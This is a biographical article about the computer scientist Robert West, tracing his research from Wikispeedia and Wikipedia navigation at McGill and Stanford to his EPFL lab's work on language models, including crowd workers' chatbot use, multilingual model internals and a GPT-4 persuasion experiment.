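# Robert West: from Wikipedia navigation research at Stanford to AI safety at EPFL's dlab

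## Training, posts and collaborators

Robert West is an associate professor of computer science at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He heads its Data Science & AI Lab (dlab), a research group in the School of Computer and Communication Sciences. The group's stated aim is "building AI that is safe for humanity". According to EPFL, the group's main project is Model Raising, a proposal to shape an AI assistant's values from the start of its training.

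The proposal concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers usually leave alignment, the work of making an AI system act on intended goals and values, to post-training, and West's group objects that the resulting alignment is often shallow.

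West came to AI safety late. For most of his career he studied people's behavior, such as how they navigate Wikipedia and what one can learn about their diets from the recipes they look up.

### Munich, Montreal, Stanford

West received his undergraduate degree, a Diplom in computer science with a minor in Latin philology, from the Technical University of Munich in 2007. In January 2008 he moved to McGill University in Montreal, where he completed a master's degree in 2010 under the computer scientist Joelle Pineau. His *Curriculum Vitae*, from about autumn 2015, lists two separate lines of work from those years. With Pineau and others he worked on a powered wheelchair that takes spoken commands, and on standardized tests for such chairs. With Pineau and Doina Precup he published Wikispeedia, an online game in which players get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links, and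 a method for finding links that Wikipedia lacks. He published nothing on the wheelchair after 2011 but was still publishing on Wikipedia in 2026.

West did his doctorate at Stanford from September 2010 to 2016 under Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist who works on large networks. About half of the 23 publications on West's 2015 CV deal with Wikipedia or how people navigate it.

At Stanford, West entered computational social science, the study of human behaviour through large digital records and computation. In *Robert West*, Facebook's profile of him as one of its 2013 research fellows, he attributed the field's appeal to log files, which record nearly every action online, whereas most of what people did before the Web left no written trace. He gave two examples of how researchers can use these files. Searches for recipes show, at little cost, which foods are popular where and when, and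 health authorities could use that to aim campaigns at groups with poor diets. In online communities, where vocabulary keeps changing, members who are about to leave stop picking up new words, so researchers can use their language to predict their departure. *No Country for Old Members*, the paper behind the second finding, won the best-paper award at the 2013 World Wide Web Conference, which was West's first major research prize.

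West spent four summers of the doctorate in company laboratories, and the first three led to papers with his hosts:

- At Yahoo! Research in Barcelona in 2011 he worked with Ingmar Weber and Carlos Castillo, with whom he wrote a data-driven portrait of Wikipedia's editors.
- At Microsoft Research in 2012 his hosts were Eric Horvitz and Ryen White. The recipe study came out of this partnership.
- At Google in 2013 he joined Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Kevin Murphy. Their paper was about filling gaps in a knowledge base, a database of facts, by putting questions to a search engine.
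- In 2014 he went back to Microsoft and Horvitz.

In November 2014 he also became a research fellow at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs Wikipedia. This mattered for his data because Wikispeedia players, unlike ordinary readers, try to reach a target set by the game. By the end of 2015 West had a paper in press on improving a website's links using server logs, which record the pages visitors request.

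### EPFL and the lab

The ETH Board, which governs the Swiss federal institutes of technology, appointed West as a tenure-track assistant professor at EPFL at its meeting of 28 and 29 September 2016. The board's *13 professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2016) described his main interest as understanding and predicting human behaviour in digital networks. The board expected him to work closely with EPFL's machine learning specialists.

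His research group at EPFL began as the Data Science Lab. It still had that name on 25 August 2021, when EPFL last updated an older biography of him, so it became the Data Science & AI Lab some time after that. The university's publications repository still lists it as the *Data Science Laboratory*, with West as director and the acronym DLAB, which the group has kept.

EPFL's introduction to the lab lists no funders, but West's biography includes a research award from Facebook and a Google Faculty Research Award, which EPFL's *Robert West* dates to 2017, early in his time in Lausanne.

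The same page lists three courses. Applied Data Analysis teaches students to draw conclusions from many kinds of data with standard software tools. A doctoral seminar covers advanced topics in machine learning, and a second seminar covers computational social science through an introductory book and research papers. In 2024, West published an article with Kristina Gligorić, Tiziano Piccardi and Jake Hofman about having students repeat the data analyses of existing studies in class, which both trains the students and tests the studies.

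The ETH Board promoted West to associate professor at its meeting of 6 and 7 March 2024. Its announcement, *24 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2024), lists his subjects as the structure of social networks, the spread of information, and the ethics of collecting and analysing data, and does not mention language models or AI safety. This description of the lab's work was already somewhat out of date. West's publication list, *Robert West @ EPFL*, includes papers from 2023 on what language models memorize, on crowd workers who use such models to do their writing tasks, and on ways to make several models work together. In summer 2024, one of the lab's studies of how multilingual models work internally received an outstanding paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. Awards for his earlier work had come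 mostly from conferences on the Web and social media.

West spent a sabbatical in 2024/2025 as a visiting researcher at Microsoft Research in Redmond. He joined the AI Frontiers team and worked on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. With eighteen co-authors, he wrote *Magentic-One* (2024), which presents a system of several cooperating agents for complex tasks. *The Collaboration Gap*, another paper he wrote with Microsoft researchers, tests how well agents cooperate. Its first author is Tim Davidson, one of West's doctoral students in Lausanne.

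### Collaborators

Leskovec remained West's co-author after the doctorate. In 2021 they and the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts published a study of how people remember public figures in news and social media after their deaths. It used the method West had described to Facebook eight years earlier, looking for regularities in a very large record of what people wrote, though its subject was unrelated to Wikipedia navigation.

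Leila Zia has been his main collaborator at the Wikimedia Foundation. She co-wrote the paper on server logs and, with Ellery Wulczyn and Leskovec, another on recommending articles to editors to help smaller language editions of Wikipedia grow. West and Zia later worked on gender differences among readers around the world (2021) and on matching section titles across languages (2022). West is still a Wikimedia research fellow. EPFL's page on Akhil Arora, then a doctoral student in the lab, lists him as an external research collaborator of the foundation. In 2026 the lab reported on a pilot in Wikipedia's Android app that tested short article descriptions written by one of the lab's systems.

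West's collaboration with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft has changed subject more than his others. It started with search logs and food. At EPFL, West, Horvitz, White and others continued the work on food, using sales on a university campus to study whether people copy what their companions eat. More recently, West and Horvitz have written about language models: a benchmark for output in a fixed format (2025), a training method with Ashton Anderson and Ece Kamar (2026), and *A Narrowing Window to Understand AI*, an editorial in *Science* (2026).

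Anderson, a computer scientist, first worked with West on what makes a news headline succeed, using thousands of online experiments, and on what happened when Twitter changed its character limit. By 2026 they were writing about how to train language models, and Anderson and four co-authors wrote the article that proposes Model Raising.

Roland Aydin is the first author of that article. He and West had already written *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2025), and the two pieces contain much of the lab's general argument about alignment. Aydin also worked on more playful projects, including a system that translates text into emoji.

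Eight doctoral students had completed theses under West by 2026, according to EPFL, and he co-directed a ninth thesis, by Ramtin Yazdanian. The students' papers with him are fairly representative of the lab's work in its first decade.

| Doctoral student | Thesis | Main work with West |
|---|---|---|
| Tiziano Piccardi | 2022 | How readers browse Wikipedia, and when |
| Kristina Gligorić | 2022 | Food choice on campus; Twitter's character limit; news headlines |
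| Manoel Horta Ribeiro | 2024 | Content moderation; fringe communities on Reddit, YouTube and Parler |
| Akhil Arora | 2024 | Wikipedia navigation; articles that no other article links to; matching names in a text to database entries |
| Valentin Hartmann | 2024 | Privacy in data analysis; memorization in language models |
| Lars Klein | 2024 | Emoji translation; groups of language-model agents |
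| Martin Josifoski | 2025 | Extracting facts from text; frameworks for combining language models |
| Marija Šakota | 2026 | Short descriptions of Wikipedia articles; choosing a language model by cost |

Between the two earliest theses in the table and the two latest, the students' work shifted from studying human behaviour to building things with language models. The change was gradual, and some people who had studied human behaviour later worked on language models too. Horta Ribeiro, known for studying what happens when platforms ban users or whole communities, later worked with West on how persuasive GPT-4 is in conversation. Gligorić co-authored a 2026 paper on using language models to simulate survey respondents.

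Seven more doctoral students are in the lab now: Davidson, Mohammad Hossein Amani, Saibo Geng, Julian Minder, Viktor Moskvoretskii, Raghav Singhal and Ivan Zakazov. Their papers are mainly about the models themselves. Minder, for example, looks for the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves inside a model, and Moskvoretskii studies how a model's character traits form during pretraining.

### Workshops, conferences and a magazine column

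West helped to start two regular meetings. One, the Wiki Workshop, brings together researchers who study Wikipedia and its sister projects. In 2015 he, Zia and Leskovec organised a workshop on Wikipedia research at the International Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), a leading venue for computational social science, and edited its proceedings. The three were still running the Wiki Workshop in 2018, by then with Dario Taraborelli and at The Web Conference, according to the bibliography in Webis' *Robert West*. The workshop had an obvious use for West, whose data came from Wikipedia, because it brought academics together with the Wikimedia Foundation's own researchers.

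EPFL hosts the Applied Machine Learning Days every year. When the ETH Board promoted West in 2024, it called the event the biggest of its kind in Europe and cited his part in founding it as a sign of his commitment to the university. A year earlier, in *24 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2023), the board had credited his EPFL colleague Martin Jaggi, a machine learning specialist, as a co-founder too.

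His editorial posts, like his research, have moved toward AI. He used to be an associate editor for ICWSM and the journal *EPJ Data Science*. ICWSM also gave him its Adamic–Glance Distinguished Young Researcher Award. He is now an associate editor of *Communications of the ACM*, and EPFL lists him as head of the magazine's AI column. The magazine belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, and reaches readers in every specialty, most of whom do not read alignment papers. Both of his articles with Aydin appeared there, *The AI Alignment Paradox* in March 2025 and *From Model Training to Model Raising* in February 2026.

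## Wikispeedia and the Stanford doctorate

Wikispeedia, which West made with Pineau and Precup at McGill, went online on 11 August 2008. Players try to get from one article to another, usually unrelated, in as few clicks as possible, and going back a step does not count as a click. They can accept a pair of articles that the site suggests, pick one that others have played, or make up their own. A high-score table for each pair ranks players by clicks and then by time. Wikipedia users had already been playing the same game informally. West's version uses a 2007 selection of 4,604 articles for schools, which leaves out obscure topics. In his McGill thesis, *Extracting Semantic Information from Wikipedia Using Human Computation and Dimensionality Reduction* (2010), West counted 20,895 games up to January 2010, more than half of them from the United States.

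The researchers wanted the players' clicks as data on how closely people relate two concepts. Such data would help a program that shops for digital cameras, for example, by showing that cameras are closely related to electronics. Wikipedia's links alone are a poor guide. West, Pineau and Precup (2009) pointed out in *Wikispeedia* that Baseball and Archimedes are both two clicks away from the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. But people choose links by what they know about the world. One player got from Seychelles to Great Lakes through Fishing, North America and Canada. Few people would think of the route through Asia and American English, which is one click shorter.

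### The distance measure

The 2009 measure counts bits, the unit of information. An event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a fifty-fifty choice takes one bit and a near-certainty takes almost none. The researchers used the recorded games to estimate the probability of every possible click for each combination of article and goal. They started each link's count at 0.1 instead of zero, so that a link no one had clicked still had a small probability.

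Before anyone has played, each link in an article with 30 links has a probability of 1/30 and an information content of 4.9 bits. If ten players then pass through the article on the way to the same goal and eight of them click the same link, that link's probability rises to about 0.62 and its information content falls to 0.7 bits. The information content of a path is the sum of the values for its clicks, so it is low if other players with the same goal made the same choices.

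Some goals are hard to reach from anywhere, so the researchers divided the difficulty of the path by the difficulty of the goal itself. They estimated the goal's difficulty from its PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance. An article's PageRank is the share of steps that an endless random walk along Wikipedia's links would spend there.

distance from a to g = (sum of −log₂ P(click) over the clicks from a to g) ÷ (−log₂ PageRank(g))

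The United States article has a PageRank of 0.010 and needs about 6.6 bits, while the Turquoise article has a PageRank of 0.000058 and needs about 14. A path that needs 7 bits gives a distance of 7 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 1.06 if it ends at United States and 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5 if it ends at Turquoise. The final distance between two articles is the average over all recorded paths that pass through the first and end at the second.

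The distance can depend on the direction. It is 0.12 from Minnesota to Minneapolis and 0.22 the other way. West and colleagues regarded this as an advantage because people's judgements also depend on direction. Someone thinking of Minneapolis will soon think of Minnesota, but someone thinking of Minnesota may think of St. Paul instead.

After nine games with Noam Chomsky as the goal, Linguistics, Communication and Language topped the list of articles closest to Noam Chomsky, all at distances below 0.1. Further down, the raw list had Hurricane Vince and Utrecht, because it included the early part of each game, when players are only trying to get away from the start. The researchers therefore had people mark where the relevant part begins on 500 paths, and trained a small neural network to do the same. The network was off by 0.77 positions on average, compared with an average difference of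 0.81 between two people. In his thesis, West replaced the network with a fixed rule that was nearly as good.

West and colleagues evaluated their measure using 1,694 games from 282 IP addresses, with 124 different goals. They compared it with Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a standard method that infers how related words are from the texts in which they occur. For each goal, they mixed the five nearest concepts from each method and asked paid raters to pick the three most closely related to the goal. Of the 1,392 votes, 64.2% went to concepts from their measure, 32.9% to concepts from LSA and 2.9% to concepts that both methods had proposed.

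Some of this lead comes from the material. LSA worked with single words, and for AIDS it returned "miscommunication" and "speaker", apparently because it did not distinguish the disease from the plural of "aid". Wikipedia's article titles are rarely ambiguous in this way. The test also covered only goals used in at least seven games. Most pairs of articles had no games, so the measure gave no distance for them.

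West tried to close this gap in his thesis with principal component analysis, which compresses a large table into its main patterns. In the version that worked best, two concepts count as related if the games relate them to similar sets of other concepts. He tested it on a standard collection of word pairs that people had rated for relatedness. Only 39 of the pairs had articles in the game. The original measure covered 12 of those, and the extended measure covered all 39. The extended measure's correlation with the average human rating was 0.74, compared with an average of 0.61 between two individual raters. The 0.74 is probably a little optimistic, because it comes from the degree of compression that did best on those same 39 pairs.

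### How players find their way

At Stanford, West shifted his focus from the concepts in Wikispeedia to its players. In *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (2012), West and Leskovec analysed more than 30,000 completed games on a network of about 4,000 articles. They knew the goal of every game, whereas researchers who study browsing usually have to guess what people are looking for. The median shortest path was three clicks, and the median player took four, not counting clicks they undid.

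The first click usually leads to a hub, an article with links to many different parts of Wikipedia. Start articles have about 30 links on average, and the second article in a game has between 80 and 100. From there players move closer to the goal's topic in smaller and smaller steps. One player went from Dik-dik, a small antelope, to Water, and then through Electron and Quantum Mechanics to Albert Einstein. In the middle of long games, players circle the goal for a while without getting any nearer.

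To test this pattern, West and Leskovec fitted a model of which links players click, using only how many links an article has and how similar it is to the goal. The number of links mattered more at first, but similarity mattered more by the second or third click, and sooner in the more efficient games.

Players also tend to finish within one subject. West and Leskovec sorted the articles into 14 categories and looked at the last three articles of each game. For goals in 12 of the categories, the most common ending stayed entirely within the goal's own category. Such endings are easy to think of, but their overhead (the extra clicks relative to the shortest path) was 12% higher than average. The most popular endings that crossed categories, many of which went through geography, had an overhead 18% lower than average. The player who started at Dik-dik could have saved a click by going from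 Water to Germany and then to Einstein.

These results, which make people look efficient, cover only the games they finished. Players abandoned 54% of games, and at each step about 10% of those still playing gave up. Games that took more clicks were therefore less likely to be finished. At a constant drop-out rate of 10%, a player has about a two-in-three chance of completing a game that needs four clicks, and less than one in three if it needs twelve. West and Leskovec used the drop-out rates to estimate how long games would be if no one ever gave up.

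| Clicks per game | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible path | 3 | 2.9 |
| Players, without clicks they took back | 4 | 4.9 |
| Players, including back-clicks | 5 | 5.8 |
| Players, including back-clicks, corrected for abandoned games | 6 | 8.9 |

They concluded that abandoned games alone could not explain the players' efficiency. The corrected median supports this, since six clicks is still few in a network of 4,000 articles. The corrected mean makes players look less efficient, at about three times the shortest path. The correction also assumes that players who quit at a given step were no more lost than those who went on. Lost players probably quit sooner, in which case the true figures are higher.

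West and Leskovec attribute the short paths to Wikipedia's links, which they say suit the way people search. Most links join related articles and a few join distant ones. According to earlier theoretical work, a mix close to this one lets people find short paths even when they see only the links in front of them.

Because players behave so regularly, West and Leskovec could train a model to guess a player's goal from the first three clicks. It picked the true goal over a random alternative 80% of the time. Finding the goal among all articles was much harder. With one click left in the game, about six of the model's top 30 guesses (20%) came from the same narrow category as the goal, compared with 1% expected by chance. The researchers had also expected that a player who ignores a direct link to an article is not looking for that article, but this clue was almost useless because players often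 overlook the link they need.

### People against simple programs

In the second paper of 2012, *Automatic Versus Human Navigation in Information Networks*, West and Leskovec examined whether finding short paths takes human knowledge at all. They wrote programs that, like a player, could only follow links from the current article or go back. The programs scored each link with a few simple numbers, such as how many links the linked article has and how closely its wording resembles the goal's. Some learned how much weight to give each number from examples or by trial and error.

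The best programs needed about 1.5 times as many clicks as the shortest path on 1,200 pairs of articles that people had also played, while people needed about twice as many. People took more than twice as many clicks as the shortest path in 29% of cases, compared with about 7% for the best program. Always going to the article with the most links took about 20 times as many clicks as the shortest path. Many goals are reachable only through specialised articles with few links, so articles with many links stop being useful after the first clicks.

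When the programs failed, they could end up searching nearly the whole network, whereas people seldom get that lost. From about nine clicks onwards, people had finished a larger share of their games than the programs had, even after a correction for abandoned games. West and Leskovec suspect that people make rough plans with something to fall back on. They also think these plans make people miss shortcuts, because players skim an article for the links they expect. When an article linked directly to the goal, players took that link only 83% of the time.

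The comparison slightly favored the programs, which received a similarity score computed from the text of articles they had not yet opened. West and Leskovec considered this fair because the programs received only the score, not the text, and people can guess a lot from a title. The programs still had no knowledge of the world and could not reason about it, so navigating Wikipedia does not require either ability.

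### From players' paths to missing links

If many players pass through an article on the way to the same goal, they probably expect to find a link there. West, Paranjape and Leskovec (2015), in *Mining Missing Hyperlinks from Human Navigation Traces*, used this to find links that Wikipedia lacks. Most of their data came from another site, The Wiki Game, which supplied 974,000 paths to Wikispeedia's 51,000. The method has four steps:

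1. Collect all paths that lead to a given goal.
2. List the articles on these paths, apart from the starting points, as places where a link to the goal might belong.
3. Keep those that mention the goal without linking to it and that tend to appear in the second half of paths.
4. Rank what remains, for example by how often players passed through each article.

Of the paths to Inflammation, 15% went through Acute (medicine), an article that mentioned inflammation several times and had never linked to it.

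Paid raters judged the top ten suggestions for 100 goals. They accepted 55% of the suggestions, averaged over the ten ranks, against 38% when the same ranking method drew its candidates from all of Wikipedia. The raters were strict, and a majority approved only 9% of a random sample of existing Wikipedia links. West and colleagues also tried other ranking methods, including one from West's time at McGill that looks for links implied by a compressed version of Wikipedia's link table. In an automatic test against Wikipedia's edit history, that method scored only 20% on its own, but 32% when limited to articles from the players' paths.

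Few websites have a game that records such paths, but nearly all keep server logs. West's Stanford dissertation, *Human navigation of information networks* (2016), brings the Wikispeedia studies together and adds a method that needs only those logs. Paranjape, West and colleagues had described the method in *Improving Website Hyperlink Structure Using Server Logs* (2015). They found that editors added about 800,000 links to the English Wikipedia in February 2015, and that 66% of them got no clicks in March. A program that imitated the editors perfectly would therefore do little to improve navigation. The method instead estimates how often readers would click a link that does not exist yet. If many readers go from one page to another through other pages, they would probably have used a direct link.

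A person usually has to check each suggested link, so the method suggests only a fixed number. It also spreads them over many pages, because readers click only so many links on a page however many it has. One version of the method scores a page by the chance that a reader clicks at least one new link there. If each new link has a 10% chance of being clicked, the first adds 10 percentage points to the score and the second only 9, so at some point a link on another page adds more. West reports that the links found in Wikipedia's full logs received 12 times as many clicks as the average link that editors added, though clicks don't measure whether a link helped the reader.

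### Beer reviewers and recipes

West's other work at Stanford also relied on records of people's online activity. The prize-winning study of how members' language changes before they leave examined two communities of beer reviewers. New members first adopted the community's current vocabulary and later stopped adapting, according to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field. According to the blog post *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, this change typically came a third of the way through a member's time in the community, whether they stayed one year or ten.

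The recipe study drew on 18 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them through a browser add-on. In *From Cookies to Cooks*, West, White and Horvitz (2013) used the nutrition tables of recipes that people opened from search results to track daily averages. They found yearly and weekly cycles, with further shifts around major holidays. They also compared the sodium in the recipes with emergency admissions for congestive heart failure at a hospital in Washington, D.C., because a salty meal can suddenly worsen the condition. The two were strikingly correlated, but the researchers called this analysis preliminary, and the correlation does not establish that salt caused the admissions.

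Recipe views are also an imperfect record of what people eat. In a survey of 99 Microsoft employees who had recently used an online recipe, 75% said the last dish they had cooked from one was typical of their diet. This is encouraging, but Microsoft employees are an unusual group. West and colleagues used the same records to follow people who had put a weight-loss book in their Amazon cart. These people changed what recipes they searched for, but within a few weeks they showed signs of returning to their old habits.

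## From Wikipedia readers to language models

### Readers and commenters

Unlike Wikispeedia players, ordinary Wikipedia readers have goals that researchers don't know, or no goal at all. *A Large-Scale Characterization of How Readers Browse Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021), on which West was the senior partner at EPFL, studied four weeks of English Wikipedia server logs from March 2021. Removing bots, editors and logged-in users left 6.52 billion page requests from 1.47 billion user identifiers. Each identifier combines an IP address with browser details, so someone with a phone and a laptop can count twice.

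Search engines account for 48% of these requests and links in other articles for 36%. Readers also use search engines to get from one article to the next. When someone opened two different articles within an hour, they reached the second from outside Wikipedia in 35% of cases. When they got there through a search, the first article already linked to the second 30% of the time. Wikispeedia players also overlooked direct links, although they were looking for them.

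Piccardi and colleagues used two definitions of a visit, because it is not obvious what counts as one. A navigation tree contains only pages that a reader reached through Wikipedia's own links, and it branches when the reader opens several links from the same article. A reading sequence lists everything a reader opened, in order, including pages found through a search, and normally ends after an hour's break. Between 68% and 78% of visits consist of a single page, depending on the definition, but tens of millions include ten pages or more. Trees that start at an article about entertainment tend to be larger and branch more widely than those that start at mathematics or physics, which look more like chains.

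Readers move differently from the players, who go to a hub and then close in on a topic. On average, the second article readers open has fewer links than the first, and after that the number hardly changes. Their steps from topic to topic get smaller at first, then larger again before they stop. Piccardi and colleagues concluded that experiments with a set target are a limited guide to how people look for knowledge in general. That limitation also applies to West's doctoral work.

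The averages can mislead because most visits start at popular articles, which have many links, so almost any next article will have fewer. When the researchers gave every starting article equal weight, the drop in links after the first page became a rise. With either weighting, trees tend to end at low-quality articles. The researchers think that readers give up on poor articles. That is plausible, but readers also stop when they have found their answer, and the logs do not record why they stopped. The logs also cover only one language.

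The lab also used public traces to study political radicalisation. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. A large share of the people commenting on videos from the far-right "alt-right" had earlier commented on milder channels. The researchers also followed YouTube's recommendations without a personal viewing history, and reached alt-right videos through suggested channels but not through suggested videos. Because the recommendations were not personalised, the study does not establish that they caused people to move from milder channels to the alt-right.

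### Turning text into facts

At EPFL, Martin Josifoski worked with West on extracting facts from text, a problem similar to the one West had worked on at Google in 2013. Their system, GenIE, uses a language model to write the facts in a passage as triples of subject, relation and object. At each step the model can generate only tokens that continue the name of an existing database entry, so it cannot produce a made-up person or relation.

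Such a system needs many passages with their facts already marked, and good collections hardly existed. In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (2023), Josifoski, West and colleagues gave a large language model sets of facts and had it write matching texts, a task it does much better than extracting facts from text. Small models trained on 1.8 million of these artificial examples beat earlier models of the same size by 57 points on a 100-point accuracy score.

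In EPFL's *Unraveling the primordial-soup-like secrets of ChatGPT*, an article from soon after the chatbot's release, West called a language model a "primordial soup" because its knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, so no one can look up what it knows or correct a single mistake. The Swiss National Science Foundation had just given his lab 1.8 million francs to develop models that turn text into explicit facts and back into text. People could then inspect, correct or delete the facts. West planned to use the results to update old information on Wikipedia and keep its roughly 325 language editions consistent. He also argued that because universities cannot match companies' resources, they should look for a different approach instead of building ever larger models.

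West was explaining a project here, not why he had changed subjects. The change shows in how others introduced him. In 2020, Applied Machine Learning Days listed network analysis first among his fields and natural language processing fifth. EPFL now lists artificial intelligence and natural language processing first, followed by computational social science. As a guest on the EPFL AI Center's *Inside AI Podcast* in February 2026, West discussed how persuasive language models are, their hidden bias towards English, and the need for a "machine psychology".

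### Crowd workers and their chatbots

West had used paid online raters since his time at McGill. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace for such work, was once nicknamed "artificial artificial intelligence" because people did tasks that seemed to be done by a computer. After ChatGPT appeared, these workers could save time by using a chatbot to do the tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated how many of them did so.

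The researchers took the task from a 2019 study by the lab about how information gets lost when people summarise a text, others summarise the summary, and so on. That study depended on people writing the summaries themselves. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers condensed medical abstracts to about 100 words for a dollar each, producing 46 usable summaries. To tell whether a person or a program had written each one, the researchers trained a classifier on the human summaries from 2019 and on new ones from ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time in tests, and 97% of the time on abstracts not in its training data.

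The classifier marked 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written, or 15 (33%) when the researchers required near-certainty. With so few summaries, the 95% intervals for the two estimates together range from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records supported the classifier, which labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human. But chatbots are particularly good at summarising, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of task.

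The follow-up moved to Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, again found that about a third of workers used a language model when no one told them not to. They then randomly divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task to see whether requests and technical obstacles would reduce this. The table gives their estimates of the share of summaries that workers wrote with a model.

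| Request to workers | Ordinary text | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Summarise "in your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use language models | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use a language model, combined with an obstacle to using one, cut use by almost half. The gentler request had no clear effect. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of 31 workers whose behavior revealed that they had, for instance by finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted it.

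The machine-written summaries were arguably better. They kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for human summaries, but they also resembled one another more. The version published in 2025, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, therefore advises researchers to worry most about model use when they want to capture the diversity of human answers. Preventing model use also has drawbacks. When researchers directly asked workers not to use models, the workers' summaries kept fewer keywords, and disabling copy and paste removes a clue that helps researchers detect model use.

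These figures are from the summer of 2023, and some of the obstacles are less effective now. Models can now read images, and AI agents can complete an entire study in a web browser, as Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. In one of their pilot studies on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

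*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a much lower estimate. It found that about 9% of participants outsourced answers in three Prolific studies from mid-2025 that had tried to deter this. The tasks and detection method were different, so the lower estimate does not mean that use has fallen. Even 9% could shrink the effects researchers measure by 10%.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 people, including 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that came from a language model, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

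### Do Llamas work in English?

After studying the many language editions of Wikipedia, the lab turned to how language models handle different languages internally. Most large models learn mainly from English text but can answer in many languages, and a popular explanation is that they process text in English and translate at the end. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, using Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

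A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. After the last layer, it compares the vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary (32,000 in Llama-2) to calculate each one's probability of coming next. Because the vector has the same length in every layer, researchers can also apply this step after an earlier layer, a method called the logit lens, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

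Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts with one obvious next word. One prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then "fleur", French for "flower", so the model should continue with 花. They chose Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, which let them read off the probability of each directly. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

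- In layers 1 to 40, nearly all tokens are about equally likely, and neither the Chinese word nor the English one stands out.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English word is the most likely, although the model is translating from another language into Chinese.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word takes over.

This looks like translation through English, but the logit lens only detects the part of a vector that affects the choice of the next token. Wendler and colleagues measured how large that part is, with a quantity they call token energy:

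(token energy)² = (mean squared cosine between the vector and all token vectors) ÷ (mean squared cosine among the token vectors)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors line up, and its square is zero when they are at right angles. A vector has an energy of 100% if it lines up with the token vectors as well as a typical token does. The energy was only about 20% in the English phase and rose to 30% when Chinese replaced English. Much of the vector in the middle layers is therefore irrelevant to the next word, and the model can use it to store other information, such as the context or the target language.

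Wendler and colleagues offer the interpretation that the middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. On this view, "flower" appears because it is the nearest word to the concept, before the model has selected a word in any language. They say they know little about how such a concept space is organised.

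The detour through English was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, and Chinese became likely as early as English. With German, French and Russian, English still came first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, whereas only 13% of the Russian ones were, so how a model splits words may matter. The tasks were also very simple, and the evidence came from one family of models, apart from a first check on another model, Mistral-7B.

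Later researchers have disagreed about whether the concepts lean towards English. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) supports the view that they do not depend on any particular language. In one experiment, researchers took a vector from a German-to-Italian translation, inserted it into a French-to-Chinese translation of a different word, and checked which word came out and in which language.

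*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) argues for the opposite view. Part of its evidence is that steering a model by adding a vector to its internal state worked better when the vector was derived from English than from the language the model was writing in. Even in that study, models did not route every kind of word through English. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) cites the Llama study as evidence for concepts independent of language, which is only half of what Wendler and colleagues proposed.

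*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares several methods for finding a model's internal language to test whether that language is partly a product of the method used. For a given model and method, the results were fairly stable across subjects and sets of candidate languages. But the pattern across layers could differ greatly between models, so the three phases in Llama-2 cannot be assumed to hold for other models.

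### Debates with GPT-4

West's group also ran an experiment on how a language model can affect people's opinions. An early version of the paper appeared as *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), and the journal version as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The 900 participants, all in the United States, each debated either another participant or GPT-4 in writing. They first rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, for example on whether students should wear school uniforms. They were then randomly assigned a side to argue. After about ten minutes of opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions, they rated their agreement again.

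In some debates the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to persuade. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no such details. A positive number means higher odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
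|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1, or 1.812 ÷ 2.812). In a simpler analysis, the average difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

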